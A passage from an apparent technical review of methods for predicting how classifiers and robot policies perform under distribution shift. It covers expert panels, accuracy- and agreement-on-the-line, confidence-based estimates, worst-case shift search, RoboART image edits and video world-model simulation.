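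3. **Private estimates.** For each of the ten shifts, every expert gives a probability that it will break the robot, three numbers for the success rate, and a sentence or two of reasons.
4. **Exchange of reasons.** Each group sees its own members' answers without names. The facilitator asks for the best case for the highest and the lowest estimate, and checks that everyone has understood the shift in the same way. Some may have assumed, for instance, that the camera rises with the table.
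5. **Second estimates.** The experts answer again in private.
6. **Weighting.** The facilitator combines the second estimates twice, once with equal weights and once with weights from the calibration questions.

The groups should also discuss shifts that everybody agrees on, because agreement may reflect a shared mistake. The facilitator can ask what would have to be true for the whole group to be wrong. Wintle and colleagues allowed about 15 minutes of private work and 15 minutes of discussion for each question. At that pace the ten shifts would take five hours, and the calibration questions would probably push the session into a second day.

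The weights given to each expert can change the combined forecast considerably. Suppose three experts put the chance of a break at 90%, 70% and 40%. The combined forecast is 67% with equal weights and 79% with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Expert weights based on only a dozen test questions can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights after leaving out different sets of three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. The team should therefore name the equally weighted forecast as its main one beforehand and keep the performance-weighted one for comparison.

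The calibration questions would also show roughly how correlated the experts' errors are. If the correlation were 0.3, the ten experts would be equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7, independent ones. A language model could supply another forecast, but Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that models' forecasting errors are positively correlated with people's, so it would not count as a fully independent expert.

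### A trial of the session

To find out whether the session works, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to different procedures and then test every shift, including those that everyone thought harmless. One set of panels would estimate twice with no feedback, the control that the IDEA studies lacked. Another would see anonymous estimates and reasons between rounds but not discuss them, as in Delphi. A third would go through the full session. Comparing equal weights with performance weights needs no extra panels, because both can be applied to the same answers.

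The main measure could be the Brier score on whether each shift breaks the agent, compared with a constant forecast at the base rate from earlier tests. A ranking of the shifts taken from another agent would be a second baseline. If panels that reconsidered their forecasts without discussion improved as much as those that discussed them, the discussion would not justify the two and a half hours it takes. If no panel beat the baselines, the team could skip the expert forecasts.

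One session with ten shifts could not settle this. If the difference between two panels' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15 across shifts, a study would need about 200 shifts for an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.03, the size Wintle and colleagues found. That could mean 20 agents with ten shifts each, or more agents if results for the same agent are correlated. At 20 trials per shift, the study would need 4,000 trials, which is a lot of work on physical robots but feasible in simulation.

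## Predicting from benchmark scores and unlabelled data

Expert panels are slow, and a team can often get other evidence faster. It knows its model's score on a standard test, and it can usually collect examples from the new setting before anyone labels them with the right answers. Statisticians have tried to predict performance from both, but nearly all of their results are for classifiers, which sort each input into a category, rather than for agents.

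### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on original and shifted data. In one comparison, models ranging from simple statistical methods to large neural networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and tested on CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers had built to resemble it. Miller and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 against its accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the points fell almost exactly on a line.

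The line is straightest on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the probit of an accuracy is Φ⁻¹(accuracy). It is 0 for an accuracy of 50% and about 1 for 84%. The relation is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + *b*.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports *a* = 0.842 and *b* = −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1, another rebuilt version of the dataset. A model with 95% accuracy on the original has a probit of 1.645. The formula gives 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 = 1.169, which converts back to 88% accuracy. A model that starts at 85% should fall to 74%. The better model therefore keeps its lead and loses fewer points.

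To find *a* and *b*, someone has to test other models on labelled examples from the shifted dataset. The line can then predict how well a new model will perform on that dataset, but it can't predict the effect of a shift on which no model has been tested.

Miller and colleagues show how such a line could arise. Suppose the examples in two categories form round clouds centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy whose probit is θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). Let a shift multiply the centre by α, push it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. The new probit is

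(α/γ) × θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖) + (β/(γσ)) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖.

The first term is the old probit times a constant that is the same for every classifier. The second depends on how closely Δ lines up with the classifier's weights. With many dimensions, a random Δ hardly lines up with any given classifier's weights, so the second term is small and every classifier lands close to a line with slope α/γ. But if someone chooses Δ because it lines up with the weights, the second term can be large and can differ between classifiers. Moving the coin in CoinRun resembles that case, since it separates the goal from the cue the agent had learned to follow.

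Real data also contain exceptions. Miller and colleagues tested models on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. On wildlife camera photographs, models pretrained on a large general image collection followed a different line from models that weren't.

### Agreement on the line

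Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without labels from the new setting. Two classifiers agree on an input if they give the same answer, right or wrong. When accuracies on the old and new data fell on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks did too, with almost the same slope and intercept.

A team can therefore measure how often each pair of its models agrees on each dataset, fit *a* and *b* to those agreement rates, and put each model's accuracy on labelled original data into the formula. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement rates give *a* = 0.857 and *b* = −0.205. The estimate for a model with 95% original accuracy is then 88.6%, less than a point above the 87.9% that the labelled data give. For CIFAR-10.2, the estimate is 87.6%, four points above the 83.6% that the labelled data give.

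The method needs several models, but they can be copies saved at different stages of a single training run. Such copies gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2, a rebuilt version of the much larger ImageNet collection. In the tissue and wildlife tests, neither accuracies nor agreement rates fell on a line, so agreement rates that do not fall on a line are a warning that accuracies may not either. Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match, and they do not match for older kinds of classifier such as random forests.

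### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier usually assigns its answer a probability, called its confidence. If those probabilities were reliable, average confidence on the new data would equal accuracy, but classifiers tend to be overconfident, especially after a shift.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this with average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 labelled original examples right. The method sets a confidence threshold that 800 of the 1,000 exceed, say 0.7. If 650 of 1,000 unlabelled examples from the new setting exceed 0.7, the method predicts 65% accuracy there. The examples above the threshold need not be the ones the model gets right, because only the totals have to match.

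In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues propose an even simpler correction, the difference of confidences, which subtracts the drop in average confidence from the original accuracy. If a model is 76% accurate with an average confidence of 80%, and its average confidence falls to 65% on the new data, the estimated accuracy is 76 − (80 − 65) = 61%. They also fit a regression on earlier shifts to estimate how much accuracy tends to fall for a given drop in confidence.

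The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, that Baek and colleagues measured. For the difference of confidences, the table shows the simple form. R² measures how well a line fits the accuracies, and a value of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shift | R² of accuracy line | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
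| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Artificial fog | 0.995 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.998 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Wildlife photos, new cameras | 0.738 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 0.263 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 |

A prediction that is off by one or two points is usually accurate enough to tell whether a model will stay above a minimum accuracy, but one that is off by 12 points often isn't. Each method's average error was at least twice as large over the last two shifts as over the first four, and only the agreement method includes a way to anticipate the larger errors.

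### Why distance is a poor guide

Guillory and colleagues tested the intuition that networks lose more accuracy on datasets that differ more from the original. They used several standard measures of the distance between datasets, including the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of the features that a network extracts. They learned the relation between distance and lost accuracy from artificial changes to ImageNet photographs, such as blur and noise, and then used it to forecast how much accuracy a dozen kinds of network would lose under other shifts.

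On artificial changes held out from the fitting, the Fréchet distance did as well as the difference of confidences, with an average error of 3.9 points, compared with 33 points from assuming no change in accuracy. The natural shifts came from how people had collected the images, and included sketches and video frames. On these, the difference of confidences had an error of 5.0 points and plain average confidence had an error of 9.2, but none of the standard distances beat average confidence. Two of those distances, which rely on how easily a classifier can tell the datasets apart, did not significantly improve on the 23-point error from assuming no change.

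Guillory and colleagues are unsure whether the distances capture only artificial shifts well or whether the problem was fitting them to artificial shifts. Either way, a distance that accurately predicts the effect of blur may not predict the effect of moving to a new building. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) found something similar with radar images. Across 50 copies of a model, the share of images classed as familiar was significantly related to accuracy on only one of four datasets. Roboticists use a policy's anomaly scores in a related way, but they compare conditions for one policy and can check the scores against real trials.

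Accuracy predictions based on confidence can also fail. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that its makers chose because a classifier got them wrong. Predictions from the difference of confidences were off by 39 points on average for these photographs. A team that collects unusual cases because an earlier model got them wrong should expect the same problem.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

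Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift. Two new settings can have identical inputs but different right answers, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. If a warehouse swapped the meanings of its red and blue labels, as in the earlier example, the sorting model's confidence and its agreement with other models would not change, so every method described so far would wrongly predict no loss of accuracy.

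Such changes are common in some fields. The WhyShift benchmark, which Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong introduced in 2023, covers natural shifts in tabular data such as census records. Most of these shifts mainly changed the relation between inputs and answers, and accuracy on the line broke down when that change was strong. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which studies 7,650 shifts between places, also treats this change as the main difficulty, because the original data may reveal little about the new relation. The relation is more stable for photographs, since a picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog in another country. That may be one reason the line looks so reliable in studies of image classifiers.

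Wrong labels in the training data can even reverse the slope of the line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks to recognize objects in satellite images, using a dataset in which the type of object was correlated with the region of the world. With clean labels, networks that did better on the original data also did better on the shifted data. When the researchers corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they had memorized every label, networks that did better on the original data did worse on the shifted data.

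Sanyal and colleagues explain this with a linear model. To memorize a wrong label, a model has to use features that have nothing to do with the right answer. These features do little harm while they vary as they did in training, but a shift can change the model's output through each of them, and the effects add up. More training data can make this worse, because the same error rate then produces more wrong labels to memorize. Stopping training before the networks had memorized everything restored a weaker positive relation. The reversal seems to require both wrong labels and misleading correlations, since misleading correlations with clean labels did not produce it.

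### Small groups inside a good average

An average can hide a group on which the model performs badly. Suppose a model is 98% accurate on a group that makes up 95% of the original data and 40% accurate on a second group that makes up the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95.1%. If the second group grows to half of the data, overall accuracy falls to 69%, even though accuracy within each group has not changed.

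Methods that use unlabelled data can miss such a change, particularly if the model relies on a misleading cue. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting performance, found that current ones fail when the groups differ in an attribute that was strongly correlated with the answer in training. They did much better on groups without such a correlation, where five methods had an average rank correlation with actual performance of 0.64 to 0.79 in each of seven categories. Garg and colleagues instead tested new data containing subgroups missing from training, such as unfamiliar breeds of a familiar animal. Their method's average error was 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset, compared with 4 to 10 points when the subgroups were familiar.

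Labels for the small groups help only if there are enough of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways to stop image classifiers from using misleading cues. Validation scores averaged over the groups consistently overestimated test performance. With only two validation examples in a minority group, a model could get both right by luck, and the researchers would then have selected it as the best.

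### When the line holds

Recent studies support both sides of this evidence. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers under gradually stronger changes and found that accuracy before a change still correlated with accuracy after it. Larger models held up better, but only because they were more accurate to begin with. However, *Data Curation Matters* (2025) reports spurious predictions of this kind for models trained on tables converted to text embeddings without curation, so a good fit alone is not enough.

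*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared checkpoints from one language model training run by accuracy and perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the right answers. The two measures improved together on familiar data, with a correlation of −0.94. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities, because it had also become more confident in its wrong answers. This is a problem for any estimator that relies on confidence.

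Agreement between language models has a different weakness. If a shift makes the models share more errors than before, agreement falls less than accuracy. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that similar models fail on the same questions more than chance would predict. The study's measure of shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth. Shared errors do not by themselves spoil the agreement method, because it does not assume that the answers models agree on are right.

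The line is most trustworthy when all the models learned from the same data, that data was mostly labelled correctly, the meaning of each input has not changed, and nobody chose the shift for its effect on these models. A team can check the first two conditions from its records. Checking the third requires knowledge of the new setting or a few labels from it. With 100 labelled examples, the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most five percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a swapped pair of labels, but not to confirm an estimate to within a point or two.

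A good benchmark score is also a poor guide to whether a model will recognize that an input is unfamiliar. Across 56 image classifiers, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that this ability improved with accuracy up to the level of a standard network, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. A team choosing between two accurate models therefore can't assume that the more accurate one will be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

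### Searching for the worst plausible shift

The methods described so far start from a particular new dataset. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag instead start from the original data and look for the small distribution shift that would most reduce the model's performance.

One of their examples is a model that diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. Doctors order it for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, so the order is a clue. To represent a new hospital with a different testing policy, the analyst adds a number δ to the log-odds of an order. Using separate values of δ for sick and healthy patients would allow testing to change differently in each group. With one value for everyone, the simulated model improved slightly when testing became a little more common and got worse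 when it became much more common. A fall in testing hurt performance more than an equal rise.

With many such numbers, the analyst cannot try every combination. Thams and colleagues approximate the model's average error after a shift as

error now + δᵀ*g* + ½δᵀ*H*δ,

where *g* measures how quickly the error grows as each number changes and *H* measures how that growth speeds up or slows down. Both come from the original data. In the simplest case, *g* is the covariance between the model's error and the thing that shifts, among otherwise similar cases. If the model makes more mistakes on patients with a test, for example, more testing should raise its error. A standard algorithm then finds the δ that maximizes the formula without exceeding a set size.

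Thams and colleagues tried this on a classifier that guesses gender from artificial face images, allowing 31 parameters to change. The search found a shift that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. It made baldness more common among older women and less common among men, and lipstick slightly rarer among women. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. The formula predicted 86.3% on average, about a point too low. When they allowed shifts four times as large, accuracy fell by 23 points on average.

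A robotics team that had recorded the lighting, the object and the starting position in each trial could apply the same idea to learn which mixture of those conditions to worry about. The search only changes how common the recorded conditions are, so it cannot detect a risk from a condition that never occurred. Thams and colleagues caution that a reassuring result is misleading if the analyst has left out an important change.

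### Explaining a drop that has already happened

DISDE, Cai and colleagues' method for splitting a drop in performance into three parts, requires labelled examples from the new setting. It therefore diagnoses a drop rather than forecasting it, but the diagnosis can show which forecasting method would have worked.

DISDE finds the kinds of input that the two settings share by training a second classifier to predict which setting an input came from. It gives the most weight to inputs whose origin is hard to predict. If people of one type make up 8% of the original data and 2% of the new data, each of their records gets a weight of 2/(8 + 2) = 0.2 in the original data and 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8 in the new data. The type then counts equally in both, since 8 × 0.2 = 2 × 0.8.

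In the earlier employment example, Cai and colleagues had withheld people's education from the model. DISDE attributed much of the drop in Maryland to a changed relation between inputs and answers, as one would expect when the model lacks a variable that affects the answer. Once they added education and retrained the model on West Virginians, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and DISDE identified the mix of people as the problem instead. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

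Cai and colleagues also examined a method that trains a satellite-image classifier to extract features that look the same before and after a shift. The method reduced the loss from unfamiliar features but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and answers, so the classifier did no better overall. A forecaster who looked only at how similar the features had become would have expected an improvement.

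### Bounding the part nobody can measure

If the inputs and their relation to the answers tend to change together, the measurable change in the inputs might put a limit on the hidden change in that relation. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler tested this on two large projects in which research groups around the world had repeated the same social science experiments. For each pair of sites, they predicted one site's result from its participants' characteristics and the other site's results.

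Adjusting for differences between the participants was not enough. Prediction intervals that should have contained the second result 95% of the time contained it less often. But when the researchers expressed both kinds of change in standard deviations, the hidden change was usually no larger than the measured one. That gives a simple interval,

adjusted estimate ± *t* × *s*,

where *t* is the typical difference in the participants' measured characteristics, in standard deviations, and *s* is the standard deviation of the outcomes that those characteristics leave unexplained.

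Suppose that adjusting for the mix of objects in a new warehouse gives a robot an expected success rate of 60%, with *t* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.45. The interval would be 60% plus or minus 9 points. No one has shown that the rule holds for robots. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler explain the rule with a model in which many small, random disturbances affect everything about equally, as might happen when careful researchers repeat a study elsewhere. A warehouse that changes its labels but keeps the same parcels has a *t* of zero despite a large hidden change. The rule also doesn't cover conditions that never appeared in the original data.

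### Predicting from the demands of a task

A single benchmark score cannot show which questions a model will get wrong. ADeLe (Zhou et al., 2025) rates each question on 18 scales for how much it demands particular abilities and kinds of knowledge. A simple predictor learns from a model's past answers how the model's success depends on those demands. Because the scales are the same for every subject, the predictor can be applied to tasks the model has never attempted. On tasks and benchmarks held out from its training, the predictor beat others that used the question text directly.

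People are poor judges of what a model will find difficult, so this method gives each model its own profile of strengths and weaknesses. It should help most when a shift makes a task harder in a way that the scales capture, and less when the agent has learned the wrong goal, because a level with the coin in an unusual place may demand no more skill than any other.

### Agents that act over many steps

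The tests of accuracy on the line, agreement and confidence described here all used models that give one answer to each input, but an agent's errors accumulate over many steps. If a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in 82% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time will succeed in 54%. A two-point error in estimating accuracy per step would become an error of about 28 points in estimating task success. Agents can often recover from mistakes, which makes the real relation between accuracy per step and task success harder to calculate.

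The unlabelled data are also harder to obtain. A hospital can collect images before it installs a classifier, but what a robot sees depends on what it does, so recordings of a person doing the job may not include situations that the robot's own actions create. Agreement is harder to interpret too, because two policies that grasp a cup from different sides disagree even though both may succeed.

A team could still check whether success rates with and without a shift fall on a line by running many saved copies of a policy in simulation. This would take far more trials than most robot studies use. At 20 trials per copy, each success rate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which would obscure any line. Running 400 trials per copy would reduce the error to 2.5 points.

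Fujimoto and colleagues propose a different forecast for agents trained with reinforcement learning. They track an agent's score from one episode to the next while shifts occur at random times, fit a trend, and extend it 100 episodes ahead with a 99% prediction interval. They illustrate why the trend matters with three imaginary agents that have the same average score, one of which starts highest and declines fastest. Their examples include Atari games with tampered images and teams in which some agents are replaced. The method can predict how a decline will continue, but only after the agent has begun to encounter the shifts that cause it.

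## Predicting from edited images and simulated worlds

Most of the statistical methods above need data from the new setting, but a robotics team often wants a forecast for a condition that nobody has set up yet. The team can generate images of that condition instead. One approach edits photographs of the robot's usual scene and measures how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy. Another runs the policy in a generated video. Researchers have compared both kinds of forecast with trials of real robots under named shifts, so this evidence is more direct than the studies of classifiers, quizzes and expert panels.

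### How RoboART makes a forecast

Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built RoboART, short for robotics automated red teaming. It starts from photographs that the robot's cameras took at the beginning of ordinary episodes. For each factor, a person writes an editing instruction, for example to add a black trash can at the edge of the mat without covering any objects. The image generator Imagen 3 produces four edited versions of each photograph. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compares them with the original and picks the best one, or rejects all four if none shows the requested change. The researchers gave Gemini a shortened instruction because the full one made it reject many acceptable edits.

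Each edited image then goes through the policy's own network. Partway through, the network turns the image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, from which later layers compute the robot's movement. RoboART compares this embedding with those of photographs from training. The cosine distance between two embeddings *u* and *v* is

1 − *u*·*v*/(‖*u*‖‖*v*‖),

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The image's anomaly score is its average distance from the *k* most similar training photographs, where *k* is a small number such as 5 or 10. The comparison uses the policy's embedding because a change that looks dramatic to a person may barely affect the numbers that determine the robot's movement.

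RoboART raises an alarm for any image whose score is above a threshold. It sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a general way of choosing a cutoff from examples kept out of training. If the policy's nominal success rate is *R* and there are *n* such photographs of nominal conditions, the threshold is the score in position

⌈(*n* + 1)*R*⌉

when the scores run from lowest to highest. The brackets mean rounding up. With 70 photographs and a success rate of 65%, (70 + 1) × 0.65 is 46.15, so the threshold is the 47th-lowest score. A new photograph of the same conditions is equally likely to land in any of the 71 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 24-in-71 chance, or 34%, of scoring above the threshold, just under the policy's nominal failure rate of 35%.

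RoboART forecasts a policy's success rate under a shift as one minus the shift's alarm rate. For example, if a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, and 88 of 100 images edited to show blue light score above the threshold, its forecast success rate under blue light is 12%.

The conformal guarantee covers only new photographs of nominal conditions. It does not imply that failures will rise in step with alarms after a shift. Majumdar and colleagues treat that relationship as a hypothesis to test. Like average thresholded confidence, RoboART matches only the total number of flagged cases to the total number of failures on familiar data, so the nominal photographs that set off alarms need not come from the episodes in which the robot fails.

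### RoboART's forecasts and real trials

The test used a robot arm that had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations to grasp objects on a pink mat. Both policies were diffusion policies, which generate a movement by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. The plain policy generated every movement this way, while the hybrid policy could also output a single point for the arm to reach and let a conventional planner find the path. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials under nominal conditions. Majumdar and colleagues made forecasts from 100 edited images for each of their twelve factors, then ran each policy at least 20 times under every factor.

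They also repeated the forecasts with about 20 real photographs from each changed condition, to check the alarm step without the image editing.

| | Hybrid policy | Plain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Mean absolute error, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, real photographs | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mean absolute error, real photographs | 0.20 | 0.21 |

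The hybrid policy's error of 0.10 is close to the best possible, because noise in 20 trials can alone produce an average error of about 0.09. Majumdar and colleagues describe errors of up to 0.19 as roughly within the range of noise, but 0.19 is about twice what noise alone should produce. The rank correlations are also uncertain because there were only twelve factors. A measured value of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9.

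RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table's height would do much more harm than a person standing nearby. A change of only a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%. Majumdar and colleagues present this as a failure of intuition, since the training data had varied where objects lay on the table and one might expect the policy to cope with a small change in height. But they collected no forecasts from people, so they are only guessing what people would expect. A roboticist might have ranked table height first, because changing it moves every object relative to the overhead camera.

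They also did not compare RoboART with a simple baseline, such as using one policy's measured ranking as the forecast for the other.

The forecasts depend on *k* and on how many training photographs RoboART uses for comparison. Across the settings Majumdar and colleagues tried, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the plain one. Their main results use settings that gave correlations near the top of both ranges. A team with a new robot would have to choose these settings without knowing the outcomes.

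The check with real photographs raises a similar concern. For the hybrid policy, the forecast error was twice as large with real photographs as with edited ones, though one would expect real photographs to give better forecasts. Majumdar and colleagues point out that having fewer images adds noise, but part of the original accuracy may also have been luck. For the plain policy, the usual threshold flagged most of the real photographs, so they recalculated it as if the nominal success rate were 80% instead of 65%. A forecaster could not have known before seeing the trial results that the threshold needed this correction.

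Majumdar and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose new training data. They recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the forecasts for the hybrid policy were worst: blue light, the changed table height and a blue background. After further training, success was two to seven times as high in those conditions, and two to five times as high under the other colours of light and background, for which they had collected no new demonstrations. They did not compare this policy with one trained on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using the forecasts.

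### Where edited images fall short

Edited images differ from real ones in ways that could affect a forecast. The lighting edits changed colours but did not move shadows as a real lamp would. The generator edited the overhead and wrist images separately, so a new object could have a different shape in each view.

For table height, the generator recoloured the mat, and the researchers then zoomed in on the table. A new mat colour can raise the anomaly score by itself, so RoboART's correct prediction about table height may be partly due to the mat's colour.

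The method also examines only the first moment of an episode. A scene can look familiar at the start and the robot can still fail later, for example by letting an object slip out of the gripper. A high alarm rate also does not indicate whether the robot will miss the object or confidently pick up the wrong one. Predicting that requires simulating what the robot does next.

### Acting inside a generated video

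A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what an agent would observe after each action. Conventional simulators calculate motion from programmed laws of physics. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robotic Video World Models* that these simulators simplify the physics, struggle with soft objects such as cloth, and need someone to build each object carefully. Video world models learn from recordings instead. They can show a much wider range of scenes, but objects in them sometimes appear, vanish or change shape.

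To forecast a success rate, researchers run the policy in a loop with the world model. The policy receives a starting image and an instruction and chooses a movement. The world model generates the images that should follow, and the policy uses them to choose its next movement. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the robot completed the task.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used Veo 2, Google's video generator, to predict how robot policies would perform in changed scenes. They first trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings. To create a shift, they edited an overhead photograph and had another version of Veo generate the views from the other three cameras. They then ran the policy in the generated scene for eight seconds, and people scored the videos. To check the forecasts, they rebuilt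 the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks with a two-armed robot.

The experiments covered four kinds of shift: a coloured cloth in the background, a small unfamiliar toy, a large unfamiliar toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the policy that did best under normal conditions, the simulation predicted that the toys would harm performance the least, the cloth more, and handling an unfamiliar object the most. The real trials showed the same order.

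Choromanski and colleagues scored the ranking by mean maximum rank violation. If *Rᵢ* is the real success rate under condition *i*, then

violation(*i*, *j*) = |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| if the forecast puts *i* and *j* in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

The score takes the largest violation for each condition and averages these over all conditions. Suppose a policy's real success rates under four shifts are 70%, 66%, 50% and 20%. A forecast that swaps the first two shifts gets a score of (0.04 + 0.04 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.02, while one that swaps the last two gets 0.15. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8 for both forecasts.

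The simulation scored 0.06 on the four kinds of shift. Ranking them perfectly would score 0, so the forecast had at least one small mistake, possibly between the two sizes of toy. If a single swapped pair caused the whole score, the real success rates for that pair differed by 12 percentage points.

The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but the predicted rates were lower than the real ones. The correlation can reach 1 even when every prediction is too low, because it requires only that the points fall on a rising line. A team could therefore use the forecasts to decide which shift to test first, but not to determine whether the robot would meet a minimum success rate.

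Generated videos can also suggest how a policy will fail. When the instruction was to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a banana. Choromanski and colleagues attribute a significant portion of the failures with unfamiliar objects to such mistakes. They also generated hazardous scenes. In one, the simulated robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors inside. When they rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes. Because these examples were ones that recurred on the real robot, they do not show how often the simulation predicts dangers that would not occur.

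### Comparing policies is easier than comparing shifts

Several later world models agree closely with success measured in real trials or conventional simulators. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started from images in RoboArena, a shared test of real robots, and generated 4,186 videos in about 100 hours on one H100 chip. Its judge, GPT-4o, gave partial credit for progress made before the video went wrong, so that a vanished object would not count as the policy's mistake. *ProWorld* (2026) also used real trials as its reference, while *PrimeSim* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026) used conventional simulators.

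| World model | What it compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 policies | 0.97 |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 policies | 1.00 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of a policy and a task | 0.94 |
| *DreamTrue* | 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty | 0.94 |

These results mostly show that world models can be used to tell good policies from bad ones. The eight policies in *PrimeSim* had success rates from 29% to 85%, so many pairs were easy to order. The effects of two shifts on one policy may differ much less. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that gets into new situations.

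Some tests are also easier because they replay recorded actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but its world model received each policy's full sequence of actions in advance. The policies never responded to generated images, so a small error in the video could not cause them to make further mistakes. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) cautions that accurate replay alone does not show that a world model can evaluate policies.

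An earlier test shows how a ranking can fail when the policy changes. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained a world model partly on recordings of a policy called OpenVLA. On four groups of simulated tasks, the policy's real success rates averaged 67%, while the world model's estimates averaged 42%. The researchers then added three levels of random noise to the policy's actions. At the lowest level, real success was 9%, but the world model's estimate was 50%. The estimates ranked the four groups of tasks correctly, and also the three noise levels. But they ranked the noisy policy at least as highly as the original, although its real success rate was more than 50 points lower.

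### Changes near the point of failure

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested seven world models on small changes that cause a policy to start failing. They used conventional simulators as the reference. In one of these, RoboTwin, they moved an object in steps of 4 cm, turned it in steps of 20 degrees or resized it in steps of 0.2 times its original size, and ran the policy ten times at each step. They counted two neighbouring steps as a candidate boundary if the policy's success rate differed between them by at least 30 percentage points.

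They chose 60 such pairs and measured each again with ten new runs at each end. The second measurement matters because a large difference in the first could be partly luck. Finally, they ran the same policies ten times at each end inside each world model.

In 400 of the 420 combinations of a world model and a boundary (95.2%), the model understated the change in success. The best model for each kind of change was off by 46 to 50 points on average, while two sets of runs in the reference simulator differed by at most 2. The models also had trouble predicting which end of the pair was worse. The best were right 69% of the time for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size.

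In one case, a policy had to pick up and adjust a bottle. It succeeded every time when the bottle was turned by 60 degrees and failed every time at 80 degrees. Four world models predicted that success would increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

Predictions were even less informative in a second simulator, LIBERO, where no model got the direction right more than 18% of the time for any kind of change. A prediction of no change counted as wrong, so a model could do worse than guessing. When one policy's real success rate fell from 100% to 70% as a book turned another 10 degrees, three models predicted 0% at both angles. World models can therefore miss a boundary by being too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

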